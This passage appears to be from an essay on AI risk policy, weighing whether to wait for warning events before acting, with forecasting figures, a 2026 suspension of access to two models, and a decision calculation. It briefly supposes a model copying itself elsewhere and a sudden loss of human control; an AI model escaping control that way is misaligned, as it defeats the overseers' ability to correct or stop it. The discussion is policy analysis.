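A patient with a yellow tag can wait because someone will probably notice if they get worse, and an operation can still save them. Some LEAP panellists think AI risk is similar, because they expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules in time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2035.

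There is some evidence that governments can act before a disaster. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But both models were already in use, and a similar order would come too late if a model had copied itself elsewhere.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If people lost control that suddenly, they might see only one clear sign of the danger.

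How much this matters depends on how likely a usable warning is to come first. Suppose again that a programme removes the whole risk of a loss 100 times its cost, that it would work just as well after a warning, and that there are no false alarms. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should wait only if at least two-thirds of the possible catastrophes would give a warning in time, while someone who puts it at 0.38% should wait in any case. The case for waiting is weaker if the programme takes years to have an effect, as training safety researchers does, because the warning would have to come years earlier to be useful.

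The remedy may be hard to undo as well. A government can end a research grant or lift a six-month pause if the danger turns out to be small. Dismantling a permanent system for monitoring everyone's computers would be much harder, and a country that gave up an industry might never get it back. Someone who doubts both the probability and the warnings has good reason to start with reversible measures, and to begin early with those that take longest to work.
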